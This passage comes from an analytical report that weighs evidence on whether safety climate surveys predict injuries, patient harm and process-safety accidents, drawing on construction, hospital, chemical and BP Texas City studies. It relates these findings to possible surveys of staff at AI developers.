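Beus and colleagues therefore treat retrospective studies as evidence about how much injuries affect climate. Their estimate for this, −0.29, is slightly stronger than the −0.24 for the effect of climate on injuries, but the margins of error overlap so much that the difference means little.

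Workers have good reason to lower their opinion of management after an accident, because the accident is evidence of how their managers run the site. But an opinion formed after the accident did not predict it. If an AI company surveyed its staff a month after a release that went badly, low scores would be unsurprising and would not show that a survey before the release could have given a warning.

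Measuring climate before counting accidents does not fully solve the problem of accidents affecting climate scores. A site with dangerous equipment will tend to have accidents this year and next. This year's accidents lower its climate score, and the low score then appears to predict next year's accidents.

In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) followed 42 sites of a multinational chemical company for about two years before and two years after a staff survey, and matched the answers of 7,467 employees with more than 14,000 incident records. A site's rate of minor incidents in the year after the survey correlated at 0.90 with its rate in the year before, but at only −0.21 with its climate score. Past incident rates therefore predicted minor incidents far better than the survey did. The researchers controlled for the type of chemical process,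 the region and several other differences between sites, but not for earlier incidents, so their results cannot show whether the survey helps predict incidents beyond what a site's own record already does.

AI developers probably have no incident records as long or as consistent as this company's. Researchers there would have fewer good alternatives to a survey for forecasting incidents, but they would also find the survey's forecasts harder to check.

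Accidents do not always lower safety climate scores. Bergman and colleagues describe a five-year study of workgroups by Neal and Griffin (2006), in which accidents had no direct relationship with later climate. Climate in the second year predicted accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth, so the fifth-year result looks more like chance than a real predictive effect.

### What a correlation of −0.24 is worth

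Squaring the correlation of −0.24 shows that about 6 per cent of the variation in injury rates between groups goes along with survey scores. The rest is related to other things, including luck. In practice the share is nearer 5 per cent, because −0.24 includes a correction for imperfect questionnaires and a manager has only the uncorrected scores.

Suppose a regulator picks two building sites at random and predicts that the one with the better climate score will have the lower injury rate. If both measures follow a bell curve, the prediction will be right about 58 per cent of the time. If the regulator instead inspected the ten worst-scoring sites out of 100, about two of them would be among the ten with the highest injury rates, compared with one if the regulator had chosen ten sites at random.

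That is a worthwhile gain for a cheap survey, and an inspectorate responsible for thousands of sites could use it well. But it would be unfair to fine a site or refuse it a licence because of its survey result, since about eight of the ten sites under suspicion would not be among the worst. A regulator of frontier AI developers would be judging individual companies, so it could not rely on the survey being right on average.

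The correlation also varied widely between studies. Before correction for measurement error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average ran from −0.37 to −0.07, which excludes zero, so on average a better climate does come before fewer injuries. Beus and colleagues also calculated a credibility interval, which estimates how much the true correlation varies between settings after removing the noise from small samples. This interval ran from −0.65 to 0.18. Taken at face value, it means that climate predicts injuries strongly in some settings, but that the relationship is absent or reversed in roughly one setting out of eight. Eleven studies are too few to predict which of these patterns a new industry would follow.

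### How long a survey stays useful

Among the prospective studies, Beus and colleagues found weaker correlations where researchers had counted injuries over a longer period. The length of the period accounted for 39 per cent of the variation between the 11 results. Longer counts give more reliable injury rates, so the correlations should have been stronger if the rarity of injuries were the only difficulty. They were probably weaker because workplaces change after a survey, as managers leave and new equipment arrives, and the old scores no longer describe them. However, 11 results are few for this kind of analysis, and the studies with longer counts may have differed in other ways, for instance by covering safer industries.

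Bergman and colleagues examined the same question within one company, recalculating the prediction for longer and longer periods. Minor incidents were injuries needing at most first aid, or damage below $10,000. More serious incidents included broken bones, cuts needing stitches, and damage between $10,000 and $150,000. The table gives the share of the variation between sites that the climate score explained beyond what the control variables explained.

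| Months counted after the survey | Minor incidents | More serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 24 | 5.4% | 0.9% |

Bergman and colleagues conclude that a survey stops predicting the more serious incidents after three months, and they advise companies to repeat it at least every quarter. The survey predicted minor incidents just as well over two years as over two months.

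The evidence for a three-month limit is weak. Because they had only 42 sites, Bergman and colleagues did not rely on significance tests and treated any contribution of at least 1 per cent as meaningful. But with 42 sites and eight control variables, a variable made of random numbers would explain about 2 per cent of the variation on average. By that standard, only the first three rows for the more serious incidents stand out, and they depend on a small number of events. Over the first full year, the simple correlation between climate and the more serious incidents was 0.08, close to zero and in the wrong direction.

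The general idea that scores become outdated is still plausible, since the pooled studies also suggest it. If it holds for AI developers, an annual survey at a company that reorganises its teams every few months would be out of date for much of the year.

### Serious injuries and questions about managers

Outsiders worry most about rare, severe harm from AI, and injury studies offer little evidence about harm of that kind. Two of the 11 prospective studies counted only injuries that US employers have to record, which are those where the worker dies, loses consciousness, misses work, moves to lighter duties or needs more than first aid. These two averaged −0.08, while the other nine, which also counted lesser injuries, averaged −0.26. However, the two studies covered only 50 groups in total, and the confidence interval ran from −0.35 to 0.19, so the true relationship could be zero or as strong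 as in the other nine.

Most recordable injuries are also far from catastrophic. The chemical company that Bergman and colleagues studied had a separate category for incidents that killed or permanently disabled someone, threatened a life, or caused more than $150,000 of damage. In four years, its 42 sites had too few of these incidents to analyse.

Beus and colleagues also compared the parts of safety climate and found that management commitment was the most dependable predictor of injuries. Ten prospective studies with 431 groups gave a correlation of −0.30. The credibility interval ran from −0.41 to −0.18, so the relationship seems to hold across settings, which was not true of any other part they could assess. Safety reporting had the same average correlation, but in only three studies. Better scores for procedures and for communication went with slightly more injuries (0.19 for both),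 though with four studies and 96 groups that could easily be chance.

This is a good reason to build a survey for AI developers around questions about managers, but the improvement over a general climate score is small. A regulator who used management commitment scores to guess which of two sites was safer would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent using general climate scores.

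### Construction

In 2016, construction workers made up less than 7 per cent of the US workforce but suffered nearly 20 per cent of deaths at work, according to the CDC page *The Safety Climate Assessment Tool (S-CAT) for Construction*. Researchers have studied safety climate in construction extensively, but few have tested whether it predicts safety performance. In *Dimensions of Construction Safety Climate*, Alruqi and Hallowell (2017) reviewed 114 construction studies published since 2000 and found that only 15 per cent examined how climate relates to safety performance.

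*Predicting Construction Safety Performance* (Alruqi, 2019), a University of Colorado dissertation, contains a meta-analysis of 11 construction studies. Alruqi calculated an average for each dimension of safety climate, with a higher figure meaning a stronger link between good scores and few injuries. In studies where workers reported their own injuries, the averages were 0.30 for supervisors' handling of safety, 0.27 for management commitment, 0.25 for rules and procedures, 0.23 for workers' sense of their own responsibility and 0.10 for training. Communication averaged 0.33, but the margin of error was so wide that the true value might be zero.

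In studies that used recorded injury rates, the figure was 0.26 for supervisors and 0.13 for management commitment. One research team, led by Helen Lingard, produced all of these studies, and there were only two or three for each dimension. The sample sizes also appear to count workers rather than work groups. If so, the true margins of error are wider than the published ones.

Alruqi argues that supervisors matter more in construction than elsewhere, because building companies are decentralised and first-line leaders have more direct control. A 2012 study by Lingard's team fits this view, since it suggested that management's commitment affected injuries in work groups through the supervisors. The pooled correlations are less persuasive, because Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 between supervisors' support for safety and accidents in groups from many industries, which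 is practically the same size as Alruqi's 0.26.

Alruqi's selection criteria did not require injuries to come after the survey, so these averages cannot establish that safety climate predicts injuries. Siu and colleagues (2004) surveyed 374 construction workers in Hong Kong about safety climate and about their accidents. Alruqi and Hallowell cite the study as evidence that climate could predict injuries, but Christian and colleagues list it as concurrent, with workers supplying both measures. Goldenhar and colleagues (2003), who surveyed 408 construction workers, also relied on workers' own reports of injuries. In their data, management commitment had a correlation of 0.15 with fewer injuries, or 0.18 after Alruqi's correction.

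American contractors can assess themselves with the Safety Climate Assessment Tool (S-CAT), a free online questionnaire. Researchers at Washington State University developed it with CPWR, a centre for construction research and training. It covers eight aspects of safety climate and describes five levels of each, from "inattentive" to "exemplary". Its developers gave it to 985 people in the industry and compared their scores with the recordable injury rates of the companies they worked for. Better scores on seven of the eight aspects correlated with lower injury rates, and a weighted combination of all eight explained 27 per cent of the variation in injury rates between companies.

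The 27 per cent is more than four times the 6 per cent from the prospective studies, but the comparison favours S-CAT. S-CAT's developers calculated the 27 per cent by fitting eight weights to data from the same companies, so the figure would probably be lower among new ones. The companies also reported their own injury rates. And the result does not show that S-CAT predicts injuries unless the injuries came after the survey.

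CDC nevertheless states that safety climate has been shown to "reliably and consistently predict" safety outcomes. The average result supports the claim that it predicts injuries, but the credibility interval includes zero, which does not support "consistently". Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst used 120 samples and 81,213 people to investigate whether a questionnaire written for one industry, like S-CAT, predicts better than a general one.

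### Who counts the injuries

In the Nordic trials, the same workers rated the safety climate and reported the outcomes, so their mood could affect both. Researchers call this same-source bias, and it can also affect studies in which workers report their own accidents.

Christian and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing accidents that workers reported themselves with accidents in medical and official records. Climate correlated more strongly with the recorded accidents, whereas a large bias should have produced the opposite. Among groups, the correlation was −0.42 with recorded accidents (11 samples) and −0.21 with self-reported ones (two samples). Among individuals, the figures were −0.20 and −0.13.

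Alruqi's results for management commitment suggest the opposite, with 0.27 for self-reported injuries and 0.13 for recorded rates. But the 0.27 comes from studies of individuals and the 0.13 from studies of groups, so they differ in more than the source of the injury data. On balance, same-source bias probably does not fully explain the link between climate and accidents.

Official records are also flawed, because many injuries never reach them. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses may go unreported. The reasons included fear of discipline and of losing a reward. A workforce that expects punishment for reporting an injury has a poor safety climate almost by definition, so a larger share of injuries is likely to go unreported in workplaces with a poor climate.

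At a hypothetical building site with a good safety climate, workers suffer ten injuries and report eight. At a second site, where workers distrust their managers, they suffer 20 and also report eight. The sites have the same recorded total, although the second has twice as many injuries. If this happens often, studies based on official records underestimate how closely climate and injuries are related. Relying on these records could also penalize a company for improving. If managers at the second site won their workers' trust and the workers began to report 80 per cent of their injuries, the recorded total would double to 16 even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

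The distortion should be greatest for events that staff can easily keep to themselves. In the chemical company, climate scores did not predict near misses. They also did not predict "learning events", which employees could choose whether to report. A good climate may prevent some of these events but make people more willing to report the rest, so that the two effects cancel out. Recorded learning events more than tripled between the first and last months of the two-year follow-up, while minor incidents hardly increased, so reporting habits had probably changed more than the level of danger.

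An AI developer that counts the safety problems its staff choose to log will have the same difficulty. A team may have a long list because it is careless or because it reports problems honestly. Events that come to light without anyone's cooperation would make a better test, but they are usually rarer.

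## Patient outcomes in hospitals

Nurses and doctors answer hospital safety climate surveys, but the harm from unsafe care falls on patients. A nurse who skips handwashing, for example, is in little personal danger. On a building site, the workers who answer the survey are also the people at risk of injury. Hospital studies therefore test whether a good safety climate protects people outside the workforce, which the studies of worker injuries could not show. AI developers resemble hospitals in this respect, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm do not work for the company.

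Harm to hospital patients is also common enough for researchers to count. *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least one hospital patient in ten suffers an adverse event, which roughly means harm caused by care rather than illness. About half of these events are thought to be preventable. Even a perfect safety climate could not prevent the other half, which limits how closely climate scores can match patient outcomes.

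A safety climate that protects staff may also protect patients. Hofmann and Mark (2006) surveyed nurses in 81 units at 42 American hospitals. Units with better safety climate scores had fewer medication errors and urinary tract infections among patients, and fewer back injuries among nurses.

### Linking survey scores to patient records

Researchers survey the staff, average the answers for each ward or hospital, and compare the averages with patient outcomes there. They take the outcomes from national registers, discharge records, patients' charts, incident reports or the nurses' own estimates.

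The most common questionnaire is the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, which has 42 items in 12 dimensions. The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire is the second most common. Many of these studies use the term "patient safety culture" for what they measure, but their scores are climate scores because they rely on staff perceptions.

Researchers also have to allow for how sick the patients were. Suppose that one ward has 100 patients, of whom five would be expected to die given their ages and diagnoses, and six die. On another ward, where the patients are healthier, two would be expected to die and three do. The second ward has fewer deaths but a worse record, because it had 1.5 times the expected number, compared with 1.2 times on the first. This correction, called risk adjustment, only accounts for differences between patients that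 appear in the records.

### Complications

The strongest positive results come from two large American studies that used AHRQ's Patient Safety Indicators. These are computer rules that search discharge records for complications such as bed sores, bleeding after surgery and blood clots.

Sara Singer and colleagues (2009) surveyed 18,223 staff at 91 hospitals in 2004 and compared the scores with Medicare records from 2005. Hospitals with better overall scores had fewer complications. According to AHRQ's *Hospitals with better safety climates have fewer events*, the risk was higher where employees reported shame and blame over mistakes, and the link with bed sores was particularly strong. The complications came after the survey, so they could not have influenced the answers, but earlier ones could have.

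Mardon and colleagues (2010) analysed survey responses from 56,480 people at 179 hospitals. They tested 15 survey measures against a combined rate for eight kinds of complication, adjusting for hospital size and ownership. Higher scores on nearly all the measures were associated with lower complication rates. Seven of these relationships were statistically significant, with standardised coefficients between −0.15 and −0.41, which are comparable with the average of −0.24 for worker injuries in prospective studies. However, the complications all dated from 2005 and many of the surveys from 2005 or 2006, so the study cannot show that the scores predicted later complications.

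Rosen and colleagues (2010) found no relationship between overall scores and the same kind of indicators at 30 hospitals. This is weak evidence against the other two studies because, if the true correlation were −0.24, a study of 30 hospitals would detect it only about one time in four, compared with about six in ten for 91 hospitals and nine in ten for 179.

### Deaths and infections

The results for deaths are less encouraging. The table lists the studies reviewed by Vikan and colleagues that tested deaths separately from other outcomes.

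| First author | Where | Did better scores go with fewer deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Davenport, 2007 | 52 hospitals, surgery | No |
| Huang, 2010 | 30 intensive care units | Yes, for perceptions of management |
| Olds, 2017 | 600 hospitals | Yes, but not after allowing for nurses' work environment |
| Shahian, 2017 | 171 hospitals, heart attacks | No |
| Brubakk, 2019 | 56 units in 20 Norwegian hospitals | Yes |
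| Odell, 2019 | 49 hospitals, surgery | No |
| Tawfik, 2019, and Profit, 2020 | The same 44 neonatal intensive care units | No |
| Bacon, 2021 | 2 hospitals, surgery | No |

Among the studies that found no link, the one on heart attacks had by far the most hospitals. In *Safety Culture and Mortality after Acute Myocardial Infarction*, Shahian, Liu and colleagues (2017) matched 257 hospital surveys, with about 214,000 respondents, to 19,357 Medicare patients. About 16 per cent of the patients died within 30 days, according to Harvard Medical School, and the death rate was not significantly related to the survey scores. They say their result adds to a growing body of studies that have failed to establish a link between safety culture and outcomes in healthcare, at least with the widely used national questionnaires.

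These numbers make the result look more decisive than it is. There were only about 75 patients for each survey, so a hospital with a true death rate of 16 per cent could easily record anything from 8 to 24 per cent by chance. The scores also described whole hospitals, but only some departments treat heart attacks, and climate varies a good deal between units of the same hospital.

The best evidence for a link between safety climate and patient outcomes is a Norwegian study. Brubakk and colleagues compared risk-adjusted deaths within seven days among 46,026 emergency admissions with surveys that more than 70 per cent of staff answered. Units with worse safety climate scores had more deaths.

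A more recent positive result is harder to interpret. *Inpatient Mortality and Safety Culture* (Alanazi, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 nursing units in five public hospitals in Saudi Arabia and found fewer deaths in units with better scores for teamwork climate, safety climate and safety behaviour. The deaths occurred from 2018 to 2021, but the nurses answered the survey between August and November 2021, according to a companion paper on falls, *The impact of safety culture, quality of care, missed care* (Alanazi, Lapkin and colleagues, 2023). Most of the deaths therefore came before the survey and could have lowered the scores.

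Small samples can also produce results that look strong. *Influence of the work environment of nurses on the 30-day mortality* (Malinowska-Lipień, Put and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of 1,929 nurses at 21 Polish hospitals with the hospitals' death rates, which ranged from 1.9 to 5.5 per cent. Fewer patients died where staff felt able to question their superiors' decisions (a correlation of −0.50). But the nurses' satisfaction questionnaire supplied 137 variables, and about seven of those would pass the usual significance test by chance. With 21 hospitals, a correlation must exceed about 0.43 in either direction to pass, and no item from the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire did. Hospitals where more nurses agreed that management did not knowingly put patients at risk had slightly more deaths, not fewer (0.36), which is probably chance too. An outsider would particularly want to ask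 an AI company's staff that question, but this study is the best available test of it and the evidence is weak.

Studies of hospital-recorded infections have given more consistent results than studies of deaths. In addition to Hofmann and Mark's finding on urinary tract infections, among the 44 neonatal units, those with higher teamwork and safety climate scores had fewer infections. Fan and colleagues (2016) found strong correlations with infections after colon surgery, up to −0.96, but studied only seven hospitals. For one survey dimension, the margin of error ran from −0.01 to −0.96.

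The difference between deaths and infections makes sense because staff can prevent many infections by cleaning their hands and removing catheters promptly, and a manager who tolerates shortcuts will probably get more infections. A 79-year-old's survival after a heart attack depends much more on the condition of their heart. Odell and colleagues found the same pattern within a single study of 49 hospitals, where better scores were associated with fewer complications after surgery but had no significant relationship with deaths.

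An AI developer could likewise expect its climate scores to correlate more closely with things its staff control directly, such as whether they finish the required tests before a release, than with severe harm. A correlation with finished tests would not establish that the scores also correlate with severe harm.

### How the reviews count the evidence

Vikan and colleagues found an association between better scores and fewer adverse events in 26 of 34 studies (76 per cent). An earlier review by Braithwaite and colleagues (2017), which covered workplace culture more broadly, found positive or mixed results in 74 per cent of studies. However, a meta-analysis of ten studies by Groves (2013) found no significant association.

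The 76 per cent figure makes the evidence look more consistent than it is, because a study could count as positive if any part of the questionnaire was linked to any kind of adverse event. The neonatal study by Profit and colleagues counts as positive although scores correlated with only one of nine outcomes. A scale unrelated to nine independent outcomes would still show at least one significant link in the right direction about one time in five. The review also counts studies inconsistently. It lists the study by Rosen and colleagues as negative, although that study also found a few links between particular dimensions and particular complications.

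Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain 26 positive studies. Five of the 34 studies counted adverse events after the survey, and all five found some association. Biased answers from staff do not seem to explain the number of positive studies either. In the review's table, 16 of the 21 studies that used registers or charts were positive, as were 10 of the 13 that relied on nurses' estimates or on staff recording events for the study. A few of the registers consist of incident reports, so the two groups are not fully distinct. Publication bias is harder to rule out, since the review covered only published, peer-reviewed articles.

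Hospitals with better survey scores probably tend to have somewhat fewer complications and infections. The evidence that they have fewer deaths is too mixed to rely on. Of the 34 studies, 32 compared hospitals or wards without intervening in them, so a third factor such as staffing could explain both the scores and the outcomes.

### When more reports are a good sign

The choice of outcome matters most when hospitals count incident reports, because the total depends on how willing staff are to report, as with near misses at the chemical company.

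*Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals* found that each extra point Lebanese hospital staff gave their hospital for feedback about errors was associated with 54 per cent higher odds of giving it a better safety grade and 17 per cent higher odds of having reported more events. Treating reports as a measure of danger would therefore lead to the conclusion that good feedback makes hospitals less safe. Similarly, Brown and Wolosin (2013) found that hospital units with better scores for management support reported more patient falls.

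Studies of psychological safety (whether staff feel free to speak up) have the same problem. In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) reviewed nine studies, five of which found a significant relationship with safety outcomes. In two of those five, teams with more psychological safety reported fewer errors. They may have made fewer errors, but Montgomery and colleagues conclude that a team's reports can be a sign of either high or low psychological safety. In a radiation therapy department, psychological safety mattered more for reporting near misses that came closer to harming the patient, so the bias in reports may differ between minor and serious events.

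Reading patients' charts avoids some of this, but it can be ambiguous too. Camargo and colleagues (2012) had 9,821 charts from 62 emergency departments reviewed for errors. Departments with better climate scores had more intercepted near misses (rate ratio 1.79), which are mistakes caught before they harm the patient, but they did not have significantly fewer preventable adverse events. The extra near misses might show that staff were better at catching mistakes or that they made more. Vikan and colleagues describe this result in their discussion as a reduction in near misses, but a ratio above 1 means an increase.

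An incident system may contain very few events. In the Saudi hospitals, Alanazi and colleagues found 214 recorded falls in 680,118 patient days, which is about one fall every five months on a full 20-bed ward. The researchers acknowledge that staff do not always report falls. They also excluded three units with no recorded falls because their statistical method could not handle a rate of zero. Those units may have been the safest in the study, or their staff may have been the least willing to report falls.

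Asking nurses how often patients fall does not solve the problem, because in the same study their estimates had no statistically significant relationship with the recorded rates. The review *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* lists five studies of infections. In four of them, better attitudes went with fewer infections, but three of those four used nurses' estimates of infections, so same-source bias could have strengthened the link.

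Deaths are the hardest outcome to hide, but death rates depend heavily on how sick the patients were. Complications are easier to hide because a reviewer or a computer can find only what staff wrote in the record. A regulator of AI developers would face a similar choice. It could count incidents that staff report, but those counts depend on trust. It could instead count harms that outsiders discover, but those depend partly on who uses the model and for what.

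### Managers and front-line staff

Hospital managers, like the leaders in the Nordic database, often give higher scores than other staff. Odell and colleagues found that administrators viewed safety more positively than nurses and doctors did. But *Safety climate in hospitals* (Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) found only a small difference between managers and other staff in an Austrian survey of 713 nurses and midwives.

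People with different jobs can disagree about safety even when both jobs involve it. *Patient Safety Climate* (Nelson, Stone and colleagues, 2011) compared the views of infection specialists and quality directors at 149 Californian hospitals. The infection specialists rated senior management's engagement with safety slightly higher than the quality directors did (21.4 against 20.4).

Front-line staff's scores have tracked patient outcomes better than those of managers and administrators in studies that compared them. Singer and colleagues studied 91 hospitals and found that better scores from front-line staff were associated with fewer complications, but better scores from senior managers were not. Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) compared ratings from surgeons, nurses and administrators at 22 hospitals with the complications of 24,117 surgical patients. Hospitals had fewer complications where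 surgeons and nurses gave better overall ratings, and administrators' ratings were less informative. Rosen and colleagues' results suggest the same pattern.

One explanation is that nurses see whether colleagues follow a procedure, while an executive sees the policy and perhaps a monthly summary. Another is that a hospital has far fewer senior managers than nurses, so the managers' average is less reliable and would correlate less with any other measure. Birkmeyer and colleagues had only 184 respondents across 22 hospitals, which leaves very few administrators at each. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare averages from equal numbers of managers and front-line staff.

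An AI developer should report executives' scores separately and give more attention to the scores of staff who build and test its models. But unlike nurses, who work beside the patients whose outcomes researchers count, an engineer who trains a model may never meet anyone it harms. The employees closest to the harm may be those who investigate misuse or answer complaints, and a survey of engineers alone would miss them.

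## Leaks and major accidents in oil, gas and chemicals

Precautions that keep refinery workers from slipping do little to prevent an explosion. Slips, falls and vehicle accidents usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety is the prevention of rare, severe releases, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once, including people living nearby. It depends on work that few people notice, such as testing alarms and replacing corroded pipes.

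Beus and colleagues compared climate scores mostly with everyday injuries. The harms that outsiders fear most from frontier AI developers are more like explosions, so the process industries offer a closer comparison, although researchers have far fewer accidents to study there.

### Good injury figures at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid poured out of a vent stack, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). BP had placed occupied trailers dangerously close to the unit.

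The safety measure that BP's managers watched most closely, the rate of recordable injuries, had been improving at the Texas City refinery. In July 2004 they told a senior executive that the rate was the "best ever". But the annual number of leaks from pipes or equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, and three workers died in 2004. BP's refining executives considered intervening at the refinery but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

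A refinery can have a low injury rate and a high risk of explosion because the two have different causes. In March 2004, a worn furnace pipe burst at the Texas City refinery and started a fire that did $30 million of damage, but a fire like that raises the injury rate only if it hurts someone. A large refinery has enough minor injuries to show within a year whether a campaign against them is working, whereas major explosions are so rare that several years without one is little evidence that the risk is low.

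Managers also had personal reasons to concentrate on injuries. Consultants who studied the Texas City refinery shortly before the explosion observed that managers were judged on injuries during their own tenure, while the consequences of postponed maintenance might fall on their successors. The refinery had nine plant managers in the eight years or so after 1997, so later managers inherited many of those consequences.

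This is a problem for climate questionnaires because most ask about "safety" in general. Workers at Texas City thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophic accidents. A worker with that opinion could honestly agree that management takes safety seriously. An AI developer might similarly be strict about offensive language but careless about testing for dangerous capabilities.

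### The survey before the explosion

In late 2004 the refinery's leader commissioned a study of its safety culture because he wanted to know the "brutal facts". The Telos Group, a consultancy, surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including 69 supervisors. It delivered its report in January 2005, two months before the explosion.

Employees described pressure to keep up production, too few staff and inadequate training, and many said that investigators were too quick to blame the operator. The consultants found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. That comparison with their other clients is informal, but it is more useful than the percentage of worried workers alone, because some workers at any refinery will be worried.

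The survey therefore detected the problem, and the refinery's leader accepted the findings. In February his team presented them to BP's refining executives, who had recently demanded a 25 per cent cut in the refinery's capital spending for 2005. He had managed to reverse less than half of that cut, and the team now asked the executives to restore another $41 million in 2006. On 15 March the refinery's own safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months.

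Two months was too short to repair an ageing refinery, but some of the necessary repairs were small. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter, sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but went ahead without fixing them. BP's audits and accident investigations had also found poor equipment and budget pressure since 2002. Lack of information was not the main obstacle, so a better questionnaire would probably not have prevented the explosion.

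The Telos report credited the refinery's leader with a strong personal commitment to safety, but said that the lack of money to deal with severe hazards undermined it. The refinery would therefore have scored well on a question about whether he cared about safety, but badly on one about whether dangerous equipment got repaired. Much of what Telos learned may also have come from its interviews, so the case supports combining a survey with interviews more than relying on a score.

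### The Baker Panel's survey

After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel to examine its safety culture, as the Chemical Safety Board had urged. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker, looked at all five of the company's American refineries. Its members could not find a suitable questionnaire, so they wrote one with 65 statements about process safety, which they called a culture survey although it measured climate.

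In May 2006, 7,451 of the refineries' 10,298 employees and contractors answered the survey, a response rate of 72 per cent. The panel also interviewed more than 700 people, read company documents and sent technical experts to inspect how the refineries managed hazards. The judgements in the table draw on all of this evidence.

| Refinery | Respondents | Response rate | Panel's judgement of the process safety culture |
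|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 1,078 | 74% | Particularly strong |
| Carson | 1,031 | 67% | Generally positive |
| Whiting | 1,292 | 65% | Mixed, apparently improving |
| Texas City | 3,467 | 76% | Long the poorest of the five, apparently improving |
| Toledo | 531 | 71% | Weak |

Respondents at Texas City answered less favourably than the five-refinery average on 62 of the 65 statements. Those at Toledo did so on 56, by at least ten percentage points on 18 of them. Toledo had not had a disaster like the one at Texas City, so it would have been hard to tell from the survey results alone which refinery had had the explosion.

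Managers again gave more favourable answers than the people they managed. At Texas City, 33 per cent of operators and 46 per cent of contractors said that process safety came second to production in their work group, compared with 7 per cent of operations managers. At Toledo, 54 per cent of operators disagreed that management gave process safety a high priority "through actions and not just empty slogans", compared with 12 per cent of operations managers.

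Answers to a single survey question could mislead. At Carson, 49 per cent of maintenance technicians said that process safety came second to production, compared with 37 per cent at Texas City. Yet the Baker Panel judged Carson's culture to be generally positive, partly because workers there got on well with management. Workers who had been at other refineries in the area also said that Carson had by far the best process safety culture. Carson's technicians may have been more demanding, or they may have noticed a weakness that the panel underrated.

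The panel's experts also found a hazard at Whiting that a survey could easily miss. Thin metal disks protect the relief valves on a tower there and are supposed to burst when the pressure gets too high, but a disk may not burst when it should if pressure builds up behind it. The experts found such pressure behind several disks and reported it as an imminent hazard. Operators had recorded the readings every quarter for two years, and each time seven of the eight were too high. People who write down a dangerous reading for two years without raising an alarm have probably stopped seeing it as dangerous, so they would not complain about it in a questionnaire.

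The Baker Panel acknowledged the limits of its survey. The answers were perceptions, not facts, and some respondents may have lacked first-hand knowledge. No other company had used the questionnaire, so the panel could not compare BP's refineries with other companies'. BP's workers had not answered it before, so the panel could not tell whether the culture was improving. The panel decided that a question deserved attention when about 20 per cent of answers were negative, and particular attention above 25 per cent, but it warned that no percentage proves a culture strong or weak.

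The survey's timing is another limitation. Workers answered 14 months after the explosion, while BP was restarting Texas City with unusual care. The explosion could have made their answers less favorable, and the careful restart could have made them more favorable, so the 2006 results cannot show how workers would have answered the same questionnaire in 2004.

The panel published its questionnaire, so other companies could have supplied the missing comparisons. Two years later, researchers asked 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list about the panel's work. According to *The impact of the BP baker report*, the respondents thought the panel's findings applied well beyond Texas City but reported that few organisations had used its questionnaire.

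### Leaks as a substitute for explosions

Explosions are too rare to correlate reliably with other measures, so researchers count oil and gas leaks. Unlike minor injuries such as sprained ankles, leaks are the first step towards many fires and explosions. *RNNP and major accident risk*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, lists even unignited leaks of flammable gas and liquid among the events that could cause a major accident.

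*Leading and lagging* (Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) matched a 2007 survey of 7,728 employees at 62 sites of a chemical company with the sites' records of releases, fires and property damage in the year before and the year after. Bergman and colleagues probably used the same company and survey in their later study of how long climate scores stay useful, so the two studies should not count as independent evidence. Incidents that did more than $150,000 of damage were again too rare to analyse.

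The survey had 12 statements about process safety, and the researchers correlated each one with each type of incident. The best predictor was the statement about whether a site did "a good job of routine housekeeping". Sites with better answers to it had fewer small fires in the following year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer of the more serious releases (−0.42). Sites where workers said that problems got corrected promptly had fewer of both (−0.34 and −0.29).

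These figures look stronger than the average of −0.24 for worker injuries, but they are the best of 144 correlations in the tables between answers and later incidents. Only five of the 144 pass the usual significance test, and about seven would pass by chance if the answers had no connection with incidents. There may still be a real effect, because all five point in the expected direction and concern housekeeping or prompt correction. But the study is weak evidence that climate predicts process safety incidents.

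The statements that an outsider would most want to use were poor predictors of later incidents. One was about whether site management focused on process safety in its audits and inspections. Another was about whether operators could take corrective action, including a shutdown, when safety devices failed. Their correlations with later incidents ranged from −0.06 to 0.13. Payne and colleagues suggest that the statement about corrective action failed to predict incidents because workers at so many sites felt able to act. But answers to it varied more between sites than answers about housekeeping, which did predict some incidents.

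The housekeeping questions may have worked better because anyone can see whether a site is tidy. If so, workers were reporting the plant's condition, and their answers are weaker evidence of managers' priorities. The study also seems to have compared total incidents without adjusting for site size, although a large site tends to have more fires than a small one even when both are managed equally well.

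### The Norwegian offshore surveys

Norway collects more of this kind of evidence than most countries. Its regulator publishes a yearly report on risk in the petroleum industry (RNNP) and periodically surveys everyone who works on offshore installations about working conditions, safety climate and perceived risk. Staff at every company answer the same questions, and the regulator does not rely on companies to volunteer. A regulator of AI developers could copy both features.

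Vinnem and colleagues (2010) used linear regression to compare data from this programme with the number of hydrocarbon leaks (escapes of oil or gas), and found significant correlations between leaks and safety climate. Earlier attempts to link the programme's data to the causes of leaks had been inconclusive. This makes the result weaker evidence, because researchers who analyse the same data in several ways are more likely to find a correlation by chance. The correlation also doesn't show whether a poor climate leads to leaks or leaks worsen the climate.

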